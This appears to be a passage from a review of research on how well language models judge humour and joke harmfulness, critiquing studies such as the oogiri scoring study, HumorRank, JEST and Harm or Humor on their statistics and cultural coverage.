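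The models chose the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds, with Claude the most accurate. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Always choosing the card that had won most often in other games, without reading the prompt, was right 19.1% of the time.

Two different models chose the same card in 21.4% to 44.9% of rounds, and a model repeated its own earlier choice in 49.5% to 63.3%. Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models partly share a sense of humour that differs from people's.

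Each round has only one player, so it is unknown how often two players would choose the same card. Suppose a quarter of players would pick the favourite card and the rest would split evenly among the other nine. Two players would then choose the same card with probability 0.25² + 9 × (0.75/9)² = 0.125, or 12.5%. A model that matched players 13% to 18% of the time would match them at least as often as another player would. The high agreement between models would mean mainly that their choices vary less than people's.

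All five models favoured certain positions in the list. DeepSeek tended to pick the third card, Grok the last and Claude the early ones. The published chi-square statistics imply that each position's share of picks typically differed from an even 10% by about 4 percentage points for DeepSeek and a little under 2 for Gemini, which had the weakest bias. Because the order was random, a card chosen for its position had only a 10% chance of matching the player's pick.

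Fettach and colleagues suggest that position bias also helps explain why the models agreed with each other, but it should have reduced their agreement. They compared one model's choices in the first run with another's in the second, when the cards were in a different order. Two models that both favoured the third position would therefore usually have picked different cards.

A shared preference for certain subjects is a more likely explanation. All the models except GPT-5.2 picked cards about the body in 31% to 40% of rounds, while players did so in 21%. All five models chose cards about politics or identity less often than players did.

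Fettach and colleagues describe the players as predominantly Western and self-selected. An optional survey asked for their country, but the researchers could identify the player in only about half the rounds. They found no clear differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but say they had too few players to detect small ones.

The 824 identified players supplied about three rounds each. Fifty players from one country would supply about 150 rounds, so a model's accuracy for that country would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The study could easily miss a national difference as large as the gap between the best and worst models.

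### What people and models reward

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give comic replies to a topic. In one example, the topic is a taxi driver who has "awakened", and in the reply he offers to make a traffic jam disappear. Four native Japanese speakers scored each reply from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the replies on the same criteria.

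The researchers used eight kinds of reply for each of 200 topics: human replies with many, average or few votes on an oogiri website, replies by the three models, a deliberately serious reply, and a popular reply to an unrelated topic. The table shows the average funniness scores for six of these kinds.

| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
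| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| For an unrelated topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The models could tell serious replies from comic ones but could barely tell good jokes from bad ones. Their funniness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini.

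Noisy human ratings can't explain correlations this low. The replies fall into eight kinds, and the published averages and spreads imply that a judge that gave every reply the average human score for its kind would have a correlation of about 0.64 with people's scores. Among the replies with the most votes, GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's.

People's funniness ratings were most closely related to what Sakabe and colleagues call empathy, meaning how easily a rater could relate to the reply. The models' ratings were most closely related to novelty, which may be why they rated the unrelated replies favourably, since such replies are almost bound to be unexpected. GPT-4.1 gave these replies an average of 2.62 for relevance, compared with people's 0.94, so it also seems to have found connections that people did not see.

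What people can relate to depends partly on shared experience, so nationality could matter. But the study had no raters from another country, and it can't show whether the models misjudge Japanese humour in particular or comic replies in general. Running the same test on American replies with American raters would help separate the two.

### Comparing jokes in pairs

Models' scores bunch together in English as well. In one of Ajayi and Mitra's early experiments, a model scored jokes on four aspects of humour, and 88.5% of the combined scores were exactly 70 out of 100. HumorRank therefore has the judge compare two jokes written for the same prompt and pick the funnier one. The judge also labels what made the winner work, choosing from a fixed list that includes wordplay and absurdity. The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

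Ajayi and Mitra used two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on two sets of prompts. Both judges ranked GPT-5 first and Kimi K2 second. On each set, they ordered only two of the 36 pairs of systems differently. This makes the ranking repeatable, but two models can share biases that people don't have.

As a human check, three master's students judged 90 pairs of jokes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416 among the students and 0.432 when Llama's choices were included, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The two models agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.505. Ninety pairs are too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often the judges agreed.

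Ajayi and Mitra describe the students as native or near-native English speakers but do not give their nationalities. HumorRank covers only English jokes, and they warn that judges trained mostly on Western text may put other comic traditions at a disadvantage.

A judge may also favour its own jokes. In a trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 87.5% of comparisons, and Ajayi and Mitra rejected both as judges. There is good evidence that Gemini was biased, because its jokes won only 62.6% of comparisons on the full set of headlines when Llama was the judge. GPT-5's jokes won 84% with Llama as the judge, so GPT-5 may have chosen its own jokes because they were better.

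The oogiri study found a similar problem. Its three models rated machine-written replies about as highly as the best human ones, while people rated the machine-written replies below human replies of average quality.

HumorRank's prompts include 300 English news headlines from MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), SemEval's 2026 task on generating humour. HumorRank replaces the competition's human judges with language models, so its ranking is not the competition's result.

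Ajayi and Mitra do not identify the competition's human judges for English or any other language. Without knowing the judges' countries, readers cannot tell whether a mismatch between the two rankings reflects the models' errors or the tastes of a particular national panel.

### Scores for cultural fit

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, trained a model called CuHAlign to write funny image captions for an "Eastern" or a "Western" cultural context. The Eastern captions were in Chinese and the Western ones in English, so Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the setup may not fully separate the effects of culture from those of language.

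People scored the captions for 200 of the 1,000 test images, and a language model scored those for the other 800. Both scored from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including humour and how well the caption fits the intended culture. The published figures are averages over all 1,000 images. If people gave a system an average of 5 and the model gave it 7, the published score would be 6.6, and readers would not know that the two disagreed. Publishing the two averages separately would solve this.

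The main paper does not give the human scorers' backgrounds, so it leaves open whether Chinese readers checked the Chinese captions.

Xu and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 as the judge after testing it against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 400 pairs of captions. Each pair had a good caption from the dataset and a worse one written by another model. GPT-5.1 identified the better caption most often, although all three judges did worse when the two captions were close in quality.

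The paper calls the good captions human references, but elsewhere it says that models generated candidates and people spot-checked them. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.1 can recognise a poor caption, but is much weaker evidence that it can judge what suits a Chinese reader.

CuHAlign started from the model Qwen3-VL-8B. In Chinese, training raised its score for cultural fit from 5.22 to 6.30, but its humour score only from 6.63 to 6.68. In English, cultural fit rose from 5.49 to 6.63 and humour from 6.41 to 6.67. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored slightly higher for humour in both languages.

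If the scores are right, the Chinese captions became much better suited to the culture without becoming noticeably funnier. But the judge may have given higher scores for obvious cultural references. Researchers could test this by asking Chinese readers to choose between the old and new captions without telling them which is which.

### Three joke writers out of seven

Seven professional joke writers for American television rated the texts in JEST. They scored each text from 0 to 3 according to how funny "typical American adults" would find it. Like CREHate's annotators, they were partly predicting other people's opinions. Toplyn and Amir then kept only the scores of the three writers who spread their ratings most evenly across the scale, and used the median.

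This selection raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.68. The reliability of the panel's average, measured by the intraclass correlation, rose from 0.82 to 0.87, even though an average of three people is normally less reliable than an average of seven. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a typical panel of three from the same seven would have a reliability of about 0.66. The chosen three did better because they agreed with each other unusually well, and another three writers would probably agree less.

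The selection also made the texts seem funnier. By majority vote, all seven writers rated 41% of the texts "not funny" and 18% "very funny", while the chosen three rated 25% "not funny" and 35% "very funny". Toplyn and Amir consider this an advantage because they want chatbots to respond generously to users' jokes.

The order of the texts hardly changed: the two panels' averages had a correlation of 0.95, although the three writers were also among the seven. JEST has no ratings from ordinary American adults, so it can't show whether the generous writers' ratings or the strict writers' ratings predicted theirs better.

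Toplyn and Amir compared ratings from seven OpenAI models with the final ratings, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. GPT-5.1 scored 0.74, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 scored 0.73, and the small GPT-5-nano scored 0.29. They take the results as evidence that an off-the-shelf model can rate funniness in substantial agreement with experts.

The result may mostly reflect GPT-5.1's ability to tell jokes from other texts. Toplyn and Amir created texts meant to score 0 by having ChatGPT continue a sentence realistically, without a joke. If these are the quarter of the texts that the writers rated 0, a program that rated them all 0 and every joke 2 would have a kappa of about 0.75, slightly higher than GPT-5.1's, without distinguishing a weak joke from a great one. Calculating kappa on the jokes alone would better test how well a model rates humour.

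### Seven annotators and a strict rule

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, raised agreement differently, by giving annotators a strict rule. Seven volunteers labelled about 10,200 jokes as safe or harmful, without rating how funny they were. The jokes were texts, images and videos in English or Arabic, plus some videos that need no language. The majority vote became the gold label.

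All seven annotators were native Arabic speakers. Five were citizens and residents of countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and two were American or Canadian citizens with Arab ancestry. Their alpha was 0.88 for texts, 0.85 for images and 0.82 for videos, far higher than in most of the humour and offensiveness datasets described earlier.

The rule probably explains much of this agreement, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines suggests. The annotators' similar backgrounds may also have helped. Majority voting makes the final labels more stable, but it did not raise alpha, which measures agreement between the individual labels before the vote. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.98 for the combined judgment of seven such annotators on the texts.

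That figure applies to seven similar people using the same rule. Seven Americans might choose different labels, especially for English jokes. In this panel, the two North Americans could decide a label only if at least two of the other five agreed with them.

Sharshar and colleagues also define a harmful joke in two ways. Under one definition, the joke must use a sensitive theme to demean or target someone, while under the other, a sexual, violent or religious theme that could cause discomfort is enough. For the text jokes, they asked the models whether a joke contained anything sensitive, offensive or harmful to anyone. A model could therefore be marked wrong for using a different definition, even if it understood the joke.

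GPT-5.2 did best on the text jokes, matching 90.3% of the English labels and 83.4% of the Arabic ones. Sharshar and colleagues see the lower scores for Arabic as a sign that models need better cultural grounding.

For images, part of the gap comes from the mix of labels. Two thirds of the Arabic images were harmful, compared with 38% of the English ones. LLaVA-NeXT failed to identify any harmful image in either language, yet its accuracy was 61.8% in English and 33.5% in Arabic. The mix does not explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.2 identified 88.5% of the openly harmful English images and 47.4% of the Arabic ones.

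### Newer models

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Fettach and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Sakabe and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Ajayi and Mitra | Main judges: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B. Joke writers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B, GPT OSS 120B, Qwen 2.5 7B, HumorGen-7B |
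| Xu and colleagues | Judges: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Caption writers: CuHAlign, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, MiniCPM-V 2.6, MiniGPT-4, GLM-4V-9B, CogVLM2-19B, QwenVL with CLoT |
| Toplyn and Amir | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5-pro, GPT-5-codex, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano |
| Sharshar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B, AceGPT, ALLaM, Jais, and open image and video models including LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Aya Vision, Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoChat |

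By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models were in the GPT-6.2 series, Google had released Gemini 4, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The figures in these studies therefore don't show how well current models judge humour.

Newer models do not always match human labels better than older ones. On the English text jokes in *Harm or Humor*, GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4o by four percentage points, but Gemini 3 Pro matched 79.7% of the labels, compared with 84.5% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharshar and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro more often treated harmful jokes as harmless fun. On JEST, GPT-5.3 did no better than GPT-5.

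A developer who switches to a new judge therefore has to compare its ratings with human ratings again. If the developer has kept each person's ratings and country, they can make this comparison separately for each country.
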